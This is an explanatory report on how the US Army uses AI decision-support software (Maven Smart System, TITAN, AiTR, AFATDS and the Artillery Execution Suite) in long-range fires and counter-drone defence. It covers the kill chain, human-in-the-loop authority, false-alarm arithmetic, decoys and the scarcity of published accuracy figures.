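# AI decision-making tools in US Army long-range fires and counter-drone defence

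## What the Army wants from AI in fires and air defence

The US Army is giving its artillery, missile and counter-drone units software that finds targets, ranks them, pairs them with weapons and works out how to hit them. In Army usage, "fires" means the use of cannon, rockets and missiles against targets, and long-range fires reach from tens to thousands of kilometres. Counter-drone defence means detecting, identifying and defeating hostile unmanned aircraft. Many of the new programs are decision-support tools, which sort information or recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Some of the software also handles fire control, which means aiming a weapon at a particular target and timing its firing.

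Maj. Gen. Frank Lozano, then head of the Army's Program Executive Office Missiles and Space, described the Army's goal for AI at the annual meeting of the Association of the US Army in October 2025. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* reports that he wanted AI-enabled fire control that engages targets very quickly, "minimal manning" in some of the centres from which crews run engagements, and less mental load on soldiers. He conceded that for the near term the Army would have to wait for the technology to catch up, and he asked industry to close the gap. The article adds, in the reporter's paraphrase, that decision-makers who have relied on AI for surveillance will struggle to catch up with events on the battlefield.

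Lozano's responsibilities have grown since then. He received his third star on 7 November 2025 (Sherman, 2025, *RCCTO delegates Guam Defense System JPO responsibility to Army PEO missiles*). A week later the Army announced that it was merging his office with its rapid-prototyping office and parts of two others. Lozano leads the merged organisation, called Portfolio Acquisition Executive Fires (Kienzle, 2025, *A New Chapter in Army Acquisition*). Its 62 programmes (Edwards, 2026, *Lt. Gen. Francisco Lozano Nominated for Dual Acquisition Leadership Role*) range from hypersonic missiles to counter-drone systems and the command networks behind them, so he is responsible for both offensive and defensive software.

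### The weapons

DOT&E's *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, gives the missile a required range of 400 kilometres, while *PrSM Media Kit*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, advertises 499. The advertised figure is just below 500 kilometres, the range at which the now-defunct Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty began to ban ground-launched missiles. The real range is probably greater, because the Arms Control Association's *New U.S. Short-Range Missile Fired Against Iran* describes PrSM as a missile that would have violated the treaty.

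Sources give two different ranges for Dark Eagle, a missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) reports 1,725 miles (about 2,780 kilometres). According to TWZ, a defence news site, Lozano told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the range is 3,500 kilometres. The larger figure fits the test record better, because the Congressional Research Service also describes a June 2024 flight of more than 2,000 miles (3,200 kilometres) from Hawaii to the Marshall Islands.

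Typhon, a ground launcher for the Navy's SM-6 and Tomahawk missiles, falls between those two missiles in range. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Typhon Mid-Range Capability (MRC) System* (2026) doesn't give its range, but an earlier edition (2023) put it between about 300 and 1,725 miles. The figures for the guided rockets of HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

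| Weapon | Mission | Reach | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howitzers | Fires | Roughly 20 to 40 km, depending on the shell (commonly quoted) | In service |
| HIMARS guided rockets | Fires | 70 km, or 150 km for the extended-range version, per Congressional Research Service | Standard rocket in service |
| Precision Strike Missile, first version | Fires | 400 km required, per DOT&E; 499 km, per Lockheed Martin | First used in combat against Iran in 2026 |
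| Typhon | Fires | Somewhere between 480 and 2,780 km, per Congressional Research Service | Two batteries activated, three more planned by 2028 |
| Dark Eagle | Fires | 2,780 km, per Congressional Research Service; 3,500 km, per Lozano | First battery ready, per Lozano |
| Patriot | Air and missile defence | Tens of km against ballistic missiles, farther against aircraft (commonly quoted) | In service |
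| Jammers, guns, small interceptors, Stinger missiles, lasers | Counter-drone defence | Mostly within about 15 km (commonly quoted) | Mixed: some in service, some in competition or testing |

The first Dark Eagle battery is "ready" in the sense that its soldiers have their equipment. Lozano said on 19 November 2026 that the battery had everything it needed, according to UA.News' *US Army says first Dark Eagle hypersonic battery is ready*, which cited the trade outlet Breaking Defense. But in March the Pentagon's test office did not expect to have enough data to judge the missile's combat effectiveness until early 2027, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) reported.

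The last row of the table is the least settled because the list of counter-drone effectors keeps growing. "Effector" is the Army's word for anything that defeats a target, whether missile, gun, jammer or laser. Military Times reported in October 2026 that a truck-borne laser, LOCUST X3, could be ready for counter-drone work by early 2028. The Army also has open competitions for a missile to replace the shoulder-fired Stinger and for a second interceptor for its Indirect Fire Protection Capability launcher. In Defense Daily's *Lozano Wants To Have 'Multiple' Solutions In Production For Army's New Munitions* (2026), Lozano says that he wants several different munitions for every type of requirement. He wants to avoid depending on one factory, but the policy also affects software, because each new effector has its own reach, price and weak spots, and a crew under attack has to choose among them.

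### From detection to damage assessment

Attacking and defending units follow the same steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. A sensor, such as a radar, a satellite or a camera on a drone, detects an object, and software joins successive detections into a track, a continuously updated estimate of the object's position and movement. A person or a program then identifies the object, for example as a rocket launcher or a lorry, or as an enemy or friendly drone. Next, the unit decides whether to attack. In fires, this decision usually starts from a target nomination, a proposal by a person or a program that the unit consider attacking the object. The unit picks a weapon, and fire control computes the aim and launch time. After the strike, the unit uses a sensor to check for damage and repeats the steps if the target survived.

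The usual measure of speed, sensor-to-shooter time, runs from detection until the firing unit has the data and the order it needs. It leaves out the missile's flight and everything after it.

Different products cover different parts of the chain. Palantir's Maven Smart System fuses sensor and intelligence data and presents ranked potential targets. Two others carry a chosen target towards a launch order. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a programme to put all command functions on one shared data layer, and the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS) is new fire-direction software. For defence, Anduril's Lattice handles fire control against drones, and the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) links air and missile defence sensors and weapons.

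Lacdan (2026) reports in *LANPAC 2026* that Neil Thurgood, a retired general who once ran the Army's rapid-prototyping office, sees the service moving from a linear chain to a "kill web", a network in which sensors, shooters and command centres all connect. Such a network invites automation because it offers many more choices than a single radar and battery. With 20 tracks and 6 weapons, for example, there are 120 possible pairings for the first shot.

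The two missions differ in how much time they allow for a decision. In fires, the attacker usually chooses when to shoot. DOT&E divides PrSM's targets into preplanned ones and targets of opportunity; staff officers can study a depot for days before anyone fires at it, while a mobile launcher may drive off within minutes. If the Army decides too late, it misses a chance to strike, whereas in air defence it can lose the base. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 200 seconds, and a missile at five times the speed of sound covers the same distance in about six.

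Who can authorise firing also depends on the weapon. According to a DOT&E passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, US Strategic Command will hold the authority to use Dark Eagle, with direction from the president and the defence secretary. Faster software in the battery would not speed up that decision.

### Four kinds of software under one name

Officials apply the word AI to at least four kinds of software, and each goes wrong in its own way.

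The oldest approach uses fixed rules and optimisation. A rule might mark a track as hostile if it flies above a certain speed, on a certain heading, without answering an identification signal. Optimisation searches for the best pairing of weapons and targets. Suppose one drone is heading for a fuel depot, which the defenders value at 10, and another for a truck park, which they value at 4. A missile has a 90% chance of stopping either drone, and a gun has a 50% chance. Sending the missile against the first drone and the gun against the second saves an expected 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 11 points, while the reverse saves 0.5 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6. These methods don't learn from data, and the same inputs always give the same answer. Their weaknesses are that they can fail in cases the programmers did not foresee and that they depend on values people have to choose, such as the 10 for the depot.

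Image recognition uses a neural network trained on many labelled pictures to assign a category and a confidence score to objects in new ones. The network can search far more imagery than an analyst can, but it may fail on images with snow, camouflage or decoys if its training pictures lacked them. Users can treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes in similar conditions.

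Data fusion combines reports from several sensors into one track. In the simplest version, the software averages the measurements, weighting each by one over the square of its sensor's typical error. If a radar with a typical error of 100 metres puts a drone at 10.0 kilometres and a second radar with an error of 50 metres puts it at 10.3, the second counts four times as much and the estimate is 10.24 kilometres. Before averaging, the software has to decide whether both radars are detecting the same drone, which is harder. A mistake at this stage makes it count one drone twice or merge two drones into a single track.

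Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text. They can summarise reports or draft an order, but the text can be fluent and false. The shortfall that Defense One described in October 2025 was in these models, which could not yet reason about space or follow a battle in real time and give a soldier a plan. That judgement covers only the systems available at the time, and it is little evidence about the other three kinds, some of which air defenders have relied on for decades.

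### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much authority a person keeps. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system may act by itself, but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and engages targets and nobody can intervene.

Officials do not always distinguish between the phrases. Lozano told his audience that the Army could still have a human in the loop, or out, "however you want to look at it". Army Under Secretary Mike Obadal was firmer a year later, saying that a human in the loop remains the default for AI on the battlefield, according to Military Times. But a default allows exceptions, and the phrase specifies who approves an action but not how much that person knows. A lieutenant who studies a target for an hour and a sergeant who presses "accept" three seconds after a warning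 are both in the loop. In either case, software may already have built the track, proposed the identification and chosen which weapon to offer.

### Speed, crews and mental load

Speed has the most direct military reason of the Army's three aims. Lozano tied it to "multiple massed threats" in the air, an attack with many weapons at once that follows no pattern the defenders planned for. In offensive fires, speed matters because targets can move. The Congressional Research Service says Dark Eagle is meant for time-sensitive and heavily defended targets, and the Army wants later versions of PrSM to hit moving ones.

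American launchers face the same risk of being found. EIN Presswire's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence*, an Army unit's press release, cites drone surveillance, satellite tracking and counter-battery radar, which traces a rocket back to its launch point. A battery can leave its position sooner if it gets its firing data sooner.

That release also describes an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in which soldiers in one command vehicle directed two robotic ones, a rocket launcher called DeepFires and an ammunition carrier. The battalion's executive officer said that a section chief could "theoretically" run several launchers this way, and that a battalion could deliver much more fire with the same number of soldiers. Lozano, by contrast, promised a smaller manpower footprint. The Army could use the same automation to cut posts or to give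 each crew more launchers, and in the second case each soldier would have more to supervise.

The war in Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran also provide a cost argument for AI. Mike Tomlinson, an executive at the defence contractor SAIC, told ExecutiveBiz (2026) that both wars had shown what cheap drones can do in large numbers and why defenders cannot rely only on expensive interceptors; the article prices one Patriot PAC-3 at $2.6 million. He sells to the Army, but the stockpile figures support his point. Defense Daily reported a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the United States had probably used up between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025. Offensive missiles are scarce too. DefenseScoop (2026) puts the price of a PrSM at $1.6 million to more than $3.5 million and notes that the Army's 2026 budget request covered only 45. Software that saves costly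 missiles for the targets that need them would make the stock last longer, but would not replace missiles already used.

The case that AI lightens operators' mental load is weaker. Tomlinson says that AI and better networks are already reducing the burden on operators, but he offers no measurement. Software that removes birds and duplicate tracks from a screen spares operators useless work. But if they stop following the battle because they rely on the software to track it, their load is lower only until they have to make a decision. Maj. Gen. Denise McPhail, who commands the Army's network operations, said at the symposium Lacdan covered that critical thinking stays with people and that "we can't be over-reliant" on AI.

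## How sensor data become a proposed target

Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for finding and managing targets, grew out of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where US drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved Project Maven, which would use AI to pick out objects in the footage, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's 2026 review of a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. Satellites have made the backlog worse. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery.

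Google supplied some of the first algorithms but let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018. The project's chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, then asked Palantir to build the display he had wanted from Google. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson describes the idea as "a kind of Google Earth for war", a digital map that shows detected objects with their coordinates. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing the software for targeting in 2020 and refined it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. From 2022 the corps used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets. According to Kraus, the corps called these "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly, and passed on 267 on its busiest day.

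"Maven" is the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images, while Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform that displays their detections alongside other data. Because the two are distinct, each can be a "programme of record", a formally approved acquisition programme with a place in the budget. Palantir says the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency made Project Maven one in 2023. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the same status for Maven Smart System by the end of September. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that his memo moves the system's administration to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and its contracts to an existing Army agreement.

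The number of Maven Smart System users has grown quickly. CSIS cites a figure of more than 20,000 in May 2025, and a senior Pentagon official put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* reports that in October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands covered. Not all of these people work on targets, since the Pentagon also uses the system for logistics, readiness and budget data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

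### From sensor feed to target queue

The software first has to bring the data together. US Central Command's version of Maven Smart System drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, which CSIS cites. A camera on a drone or satellite supplies a picture with its location and time. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Signals intelligence can locate a transmitter without showing what it is attached to, and a ground radar reports moving objects as tracks. Many of these sensors use their own data formats, so the software has to convert their reports to common coordinates, times and labels before it can compare them. Cukor told an interviewer that before such tools, his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

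Image-recognition networks, also called computer-vision models, then search the pictures, and Maven Smart System draws a yellow box around each object they detect. The early models assessed each video frame separately, so a detection would flicker on and off as the model found a vehicle in one frame and missed it in the next. The models also marked far too many things, Manson told Hendrix, and analysts in Somalia soon stopped using them. Software can reduce flicker by marking an object only after it has appeared in several frames, which adds a short delay.

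Next, the software has to work out which reports concern the same object. Suppose a satellite photographs a rocket launcher at 10:00 and a drone detects one four kilometres away at 10:06. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could have covered that distance, so there may be one launcher or two. The software compares the two detections by position, time, type and possible speed, and picks the more likely answer. If it wrongly counts one launcher as two, a unit may fire at the first position after the launcher has left it.

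The merged objects then go into a queue. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), by a field artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, says that the Maven Smart System scores the fused data with a mix of machine learning and fixed rules, ranks the candidates and fills in a target file for each. Such a file may resemble the packages that XVIII Airborne Corps sent to Ukraine, which often held an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location.

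How the system calculates its target scores is not public. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, the most detailed study of how the corps developed the software, Probasco (2024) deliberately leaves out operational details. More is known about how the system ranks weapons after someone selects a target. According to CSIS, Pentagon demonstrations show users comparing aircraft and other strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel.

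The missing formula matters because a single score can combine a target's importance with the certainty of its identification. Suppose a program multiplies the two. An air-defence radar worth 10 points, with a 50% chance that the identification is right, scores 5. A supply lorry worth 4 points, with a 95% chance, scores 3.8. The radar ranks first despite its less certain identification. Officers who read the queue as a ranking by certainty would be wrong, and they could avoid the mistake only if the screen showed the two numbers separately.

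Finally, a person checks the candidate, as the law requires, and accepts or rejects it. Heininger (2025) reports in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that in the 4th Infantry Division's exercises in Colorado, AI models reviewed sensor data and nominated targets, and the commander decided whether to order a fire mission. In Probasco's account of Scarlet Dragon, soldiers identify and locate possible targets, narrow them down to the lawful ones and rank those, and the software sends requests for approval up the chain of command.

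People may have little time to decide on each target. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they wanted units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If the roughly 20 people in the corps's targeting cell split the targets equally, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. One officer described the work to Manson as rapidly accepting one of the algorithm's proposals after another.

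### What the language model does

Maven Smart System includes a large language model as well as the models that detect objects. At the African Lion exercise in Morocco in May 2026, operators used Anthropic's Claude to question the system in plain English and pull its data together, according to military and industry sources cited by CBS News (2026), even though Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. An analyst could ask, for example, which launchers had appeared within ten kilometres of a bridge since midnight, and the model would search the stored detections and write a summary. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that the language models don't find the targets but speed up the work around them.

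Some of that work still influences which targets people consider. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. If a model reports that launchers gather in the same wood every night, the Army could send drones there instead of to another wood.

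The two kinds of model also fail differently. If the vision model misses a launcher, the language model has no record of it to summarise. If the vision model labels a bus as a launcher with a confidence of 0.6, the language model may write "one launcher" and leave out the 0.6. The language model can also misreport a correct record. The analyst can catch the last two mistakes by opening the original image, but a summary saves time because the analyst doesn't have to open every image.

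### Moving the processing closer to the guns

TITAN, short for Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, is a crewed, vehicle-mounted station that brings similar processing nearer to the firing units. Palantir, the prime contractor, says TITAN has access to sensors in space, at high altitude, on aircraft and on the ground. The Advanced version is mounted on a tactical truck and takes data directly from satellites, while the Basic version fits on the smaller Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, according to TechRadar's *Palantir and Anduril awarded a $192 million US Army contract*. *ATI-inspired sprint yields new TITAN ISV prototype* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that the Army spent three months in 2025 adapting the Basic version to the Infantry Squad Vehicle. Army budget documents describe TITAN as a way to consolidate several older ground stations.

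The Lieber Institute article distinguishes between the two Palantir products. Maven Smart System mainly helps staffs nominate and rank targets, though the armed forces also use it for much else. TITAN operates at the point where intelligence work ends and a fire mission begins. It can combine a radar detection with other intelligence, attach an estimate of confidence and pass on a structured recommendation. People therefore have fewer later opportunities to notice a mistake in TITAN.

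The Army already has nine TITAN prototypes, and in September 2026 it ordered eight production systems for $192 million, to arrive within 18 months (Lawrence, 2026, *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). In an earlier notice, the Army mentioned nearly 100 systems and up to $1.5 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s TITAN Production Deal May Be Worth $1.5 Billion*. According to TechRadar, nobody has yet shown at scale whether TITAN makes targeting faster in combat.

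The Army is also putting recognition software on drones. Its aided target recognition tool, AiTR, comes from the C5ISR Center, an Army laboratory for sensors and communications. "Aided" means that the software points out possible targets to a soldier. The centre has tried the tool with an operational unit and changed it in response to soldiers' comments, ExecutiveGov reports. The centre trains the models on pictures of targets in a range of environments to help them find hidden or camouflaged ones. The Army is pairing AiTR with software that coordinates groups of drones before a planned live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

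A drone that recognises objects on board can send a small picture and a coordinate instead of continuous video, which helps when an enemy is jamming the radio link, but it has to run the model on a small computer. Col. Chris Anderson, the Army's project manager for data and AI, told Heininger that storage and computing power barely limit AI at the strategic level, but that the situation is entirely different "down at the foxhole."

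Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on drones. Engineers had adapted Maven's models from satellite imagery to drones and fed them data on Chinese ships, and the adapted models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Fitting the software to many types of drone proved hard, and the algorithms arrived late. Those models were for ships, so we can't judge from them how well the Army's tool finds vehicles, but a model moved from a satellite to a low-flying drone has to handle the same changes in angle, distance and computing power.

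### What a radar knows about an enemy gun

Counterfire, the attack on enemy artillery, has an advantage over a general search because the target often reveals its position by firing. The Army's Q-53 radar tracks a shell or rocket in flight. Its computer fits a curve to the measurements and extends it back to the ground, which gives the point of origin almost at once.

According to the Lieber Institute article, the radar supplies only where the gun was at one moment. It doesn't show what is around the gun, whether the location is in an area where the Army restricts fire, or whether the gun is still there.

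In the article's example, checking, approving and sending the mission takes one to two minutes at best, and the rocket then needs about a minute to reach a target 50 kilometres away. A targeted launcher that left immediately at 30 kilometres an hour would be 1 to 1.5 kilometres from the calculated point when the rocket landed, so the strike would miss even if the original coordinate was accurate.

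A recent satellite image or a drone overhead can supply the missing context, and TITAN is meant to combine such reports with the radar's. The unit has to decide how long to wait for them. Another minute may reveal that the launcher is parked beside a clinic, but it may also give the launcher time to escape. The choice is easier if analysts have already mapped the hiding places and firing points that an enemy battery uses, because the staff can then compare a new point of origin with those locations.

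### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

The radar also has the advantage that something really did fire. A camera searching a whole region provides no such clue, and most of what it records is harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that a region contains 10,000 vehicles and similar objects, of which 100 are rocket launchers. A model that detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects would nominate 90 launchers and 198 other objects. Only 90 of the 288 nominations, or 31%, would be correct.

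Because launchers are rare, even a small error rate produces many mistakes when it applies to 9,900 objects. If the same model searched a parking area where half the vehicles were launchers, about 98% of its nominations would be right.

A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms if the staff nominates only objects that both sensors flag. If the second sensor has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, it confirms 90% of the 90 launchers, which leaves 81, and repeats only 2% of the 198 false alarms, which leaves about 4. The share of correct nominations rises to 95%, but the staff now misses 19 launchers instead of 10.

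The gain shrinks when the same objects fool both sensors. In the last two rows of the table, some of the first sensor's false alarms are objects, such as good decoys, that always fool the second sensor too. The second sensor still wrongly confirms 2% of the other false alarms.

| Invented case | Launchers nominated | False nominations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90 | 198 | 31% |
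| Two sensors, independent errors | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 81 | 23 | 78% |
| Two sensors, 50% of false alarms shared | 81 | 101 | 45% |

Two cameras are likely to make many of the same errors, because both depend on how an object looks. A camera and a radio receiver share fewer errors, since an inflatable launcher that looks real on camera would not normally transmit. But requiring both a visual match and a radio signal would miss a real launcher with its radio off. Commanders have to choose between missing more launchers and attacking more objects that aren't launchers, and the right balance differs between an empty desert and a town.

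A radar and a camera work well together because the radar narrows the search. Suppose a Q-53 radar traces a rocket to a small wood containing ten vehicles, one of them the launcher. The model has a 90% chance of flagging the launcher and flags an average of 0.18 of the other nine vehicles. About 83% of its nominations in such woods would be correct, compared with 31% across the region, even though the model has not improved.

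### Decoys, snow and old records

The first Scarlet Dragon exercise accidentally illustrated the problem with decoys. An algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite imagery of Fort Liberty, North Carolina, and a Marine missile system hit it, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The exercise showed that the link between satellite and launcher worked, but in a war the same detection would have wasted an expensive missile on a decoy.

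Camouflage causes the opposite error, in which the model misses a real target. Unfamiliar surroundings can cause both errors. *Point, click, destroy*, a press review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Probasco writes that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps also noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed.

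Developers can correct such weaknesses by retraining the models on new images. In 2022 the corps and its contractors gathered more satellite imagery of Ukraine and retrained the models overnight, Manson told Bateman. They had a stationary column of Russian tanks outside Kyiv to train on, but smaller or better-hidden forces would give them less to work with. Training one algorithm may take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and in the first days of a war the Army may not have that many of, for example, the enemy's new launcher in winter.

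Retraining doesn't correct outdated records. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but the army that owned it moved out two years ago. A satellite image can confirm that the building is there, but it may not show who lives inside. If an analyst copies the database entry into a new report, the software may count the entry and the report as two confirmations, although both come from a single old observation. Damage assessments can also be out of date. Maven Smart System can store them, but a destroyed launcher will stay on the map until someone enters the result. The Army can reduce these errors by showing the date and origin of each piece of information next to the target, so the person checking it can see whether two reports are independent.

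### How accurate are the models?

The published accuracy figures are mostly old and measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began in December 2017. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, says that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, though both figures could be true of the same model.

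In the invented region, the model finds 90% of the launchers, but only 31% of its nominations are correct. If "accuracy" means the share of all objects sorted correctly, the model scores 97.9%, because it rightly ignores 9,702 harmless objects. A model that never flagged anything would score 99%. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless its source explains what was counted, how rare the targets were and what the test conditions were. The 70% and 30% figures in *Point, click, destroy* have the same weakness, although the fall from one to the other is still informative.

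Officials have said much more about speed than about error. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran. The count doesn't show how many nominations analysts rejected or how many of the objects struck the software had labelled correctly. CSIS writes that Maven Smart System can speed up targeting without loss of analytical rigour, but supports this with figures on staffing and output, not error rates. ExecutiveGov's account of AiTR doesn't include a recognition rate either.

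Independent testing could fill the gap. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, has no entry for TITAN or Maven Smart System in its chapters on Army and department-wide programmes. According to Bloomberg (2026), Feinberg says in his memo that formal programme status will allow rigorous testing standards for Maven Smart System and clear accountability for its performance. The most useful result for a commander would be the share of nominations that are correct, broken down by target, terrain and weather.

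## How a chosen target becomes a launch order

Suppose a division's staff has accepted a nominated target, an enemy rocket launcher 50 kilometres from the nearest HIMARS battery. Several groups of people still have to handle the target before the battery can fire. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* describes the usual steps in the 4th Infantry Division, the Colorado unit that has tested much of the Army's new command software.

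A strike cell of intelligence and fires staff vets the target largely by hand. The Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell (JAGIC) manages the division's airspace and chooses the means of attack, which can be a jammer instead of an explosive weapon. If the JAGIC chooses artillery, the Fire Control Element picks a unit based on its position and remaining ammunition. That unit's fire direction centre then calculates the firing data and sends them to the crew. Every handover adds delay and a chance of error, as the Lieber Institute article on counterfire points out.

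### The steps of a fire mission

Before a battle, the commander sets priorities. Air-defence radars might come first and rocket launchers second, and the commander may reserve the most expensive missiles for certain targets. Software then compares each new target with this guidance. The Army has used the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) for this since the mid-1990s. *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) cites officials at RTX, the system's manufacturer, as saying that AFATDS ranks targets and combines data on the situation with the commander's guidance.

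The next step is to choose a unit and munition. In the invented mission, howitzers with a range of 30 kilometres cannot reach the target. One HIMARS launcher is loaded and 50 kilometres from the target. Another is closer but has reported that it is out of rockets, so the software proposes the first. If the second crew has reloaded but not yet reported it, the closer launcher would be the better choice, but operators could not tell that from the screen.

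The staff then has to make sure the rocket will not hit a friendly aircraft. After that, the fire direction centre computes the firing data, which for a howitzer are mainly the direction and elevation of the barrel. In a vacuum, a shell leaving at 800 metres a second at 45 degrees would fly about 65 kilometres, but air resistance cuts that to less than half. The software therefore divides the flight into short intervals and calculates how drag, wind and gravity change the shell's path in each one. It repeats the calculation with different elevations until the path ends at the target. A guided rocket can correct its own course, so the order to a HIMARS consists largely of coordinates and launch instructions.

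Finally, the order goes to the crew. In older procedures, soldiers often retyped data from one system into another. Typing a 4 instead of a 7 in the hundreds place of a grid coordinate shifts the target's recorded position by 300 metres. Bailey (2026), in *Two divisions team up to transform the Army*, quotes a sergeant major in the 25th Infantry Division's artillery who says that data now go "machine to machine". This direct transfer removes typing errors, but a coordinate that was wrong at the start will still reach the launcher.

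| Step | Software's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the target with the commander's guidance | Calculation from rules, which produces a recommended priority | The commander sets the guidance; staff accept or change the priority |
| Choose a unit and munition | Recommendation | Staff choose |
| Clear the airspace | Calculation of conflicts and recommended ways round them | Staff approve the clearance or delay the mission |
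| Compute the firing data | Calculation | The fire direction officer decides whether, when and how to fire |
| Send the order | Automatic transfer | The crew carries it out |

Unlike the arithmetic in the fourth row, the decision beside it requires judgement. Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor, who runs the Army's command-and-control programmes, says in *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders' readiness across the Pacific* (Bailey, 2026) that AI will remain a decision aid and that commanders will make the final judgements.

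### From AFATDS to the Artillery Execution Suite

In *From Vietnam to the future* (Rogers, 2025), Paige Lanier, who served in the artillery in the 1960s, says two soldiers could work faster than the computer of his day. AFATDS, a much more capable system that engineers began developing in the 1980s, was designed to handle up to 120 requests for fire an hour at brigade level, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. The Army and Marine Corps used it at every level from platoon or battery upwards.

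Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll once showed a conference audience a photograph of a soldier born in 2004 at a computer running AFATDS software from 1995, according to the Field Artillery Association's *The Future of Cannon Artillery*. In Demarest (2023), *US Army seeks industry input for overhaul of aging artillery software*, Col. Matt Paul said AFATDS does fires well but "was not built for how we have to share data in the future."

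*AFATDS GETS AN UPGRADE* (Kress and Castillo, 2025) describes AFATDS as a monolithic program that needs an extensive process for each update. The Artillery Execution Suite (AXS) is instead an application that runs on the government-owned Tactical Assault Kit, a digital map many soldiers already know. Castillo, an Army major who helps manage the project, compares the kit to an Android phone and AXS to an app on it. The developers can improve and release one part of AXS without waiting for the rest. They deliver new functions every three months, according to *Armaments Center's zero-defect culture embraces Agile and other modern software development approaches* (Arnold, Hardin and colleagues, 2026).

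Frequent updates suit an army that adds new weapons and sensors every year. But each update could introduce a programming mistake that reaches a gun, so the developers have to repeat their safety tests each time. Arnold and colleagues say the AXS team runs automated tests to keep up.

The Army also wants AXS to be easier to learn and has asked its developers to cut training from 120 hours to 40 or fewer. In July 2024, soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division tried it without instruction. They completed most of the tasks and suggested changes to more than 40 items, such as putting lists in alphabetical order. Some called it ten times faster than AFATDS, but this was an impression from a usability test rather than a measurement of how long fire missions took.

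AXS sent its first mission to a real rocket launcher in May 2025, at Fort Bragg. The mission went from a joint targeting program through AFATDS to AXS, which sent it to a HIMARS at a firing point. The crew then carried out a dry fire, a rehearsal without a live shot, although the U.S. Army's account refers to completing "the launch". Until then, AXS had worked only in simulation, and AFATDS had been the only program able to send a fire mission to a gun or launcher. The test showed that AXS could take a mission from AFATDS and deliver it to a HIMARS, but without a live shot it couldn't show where a rocket would land.

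The Army planned to fire a practice rocket that summer and a first cannon round in early 2026. The cannon round came ahead of schedule, on 15 September 2025, when the 4th Infantry Division fired an M777 howitzer with a test version of AXS at Fort Carson, Colorado, in an exercise called Ivy Sting 1. The division used AXS and AFATDS against one target each. During preparations a few days earlier, soldiers spent more than two hours fixing AFATDS because of a problem with how it counts days, while the crew with AXS was online before it had finished digging in the gun.

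That striking difference comes from one fault on one day. Officials told Breaking Defense that the exercise was meant to validate the system, not to stress it, and that the staff did not have to choose among several weapons. Two days after the first AXS shot, Lanier, back at Fort Carson as a guest, fired what the division presented as its last AFATDS round.

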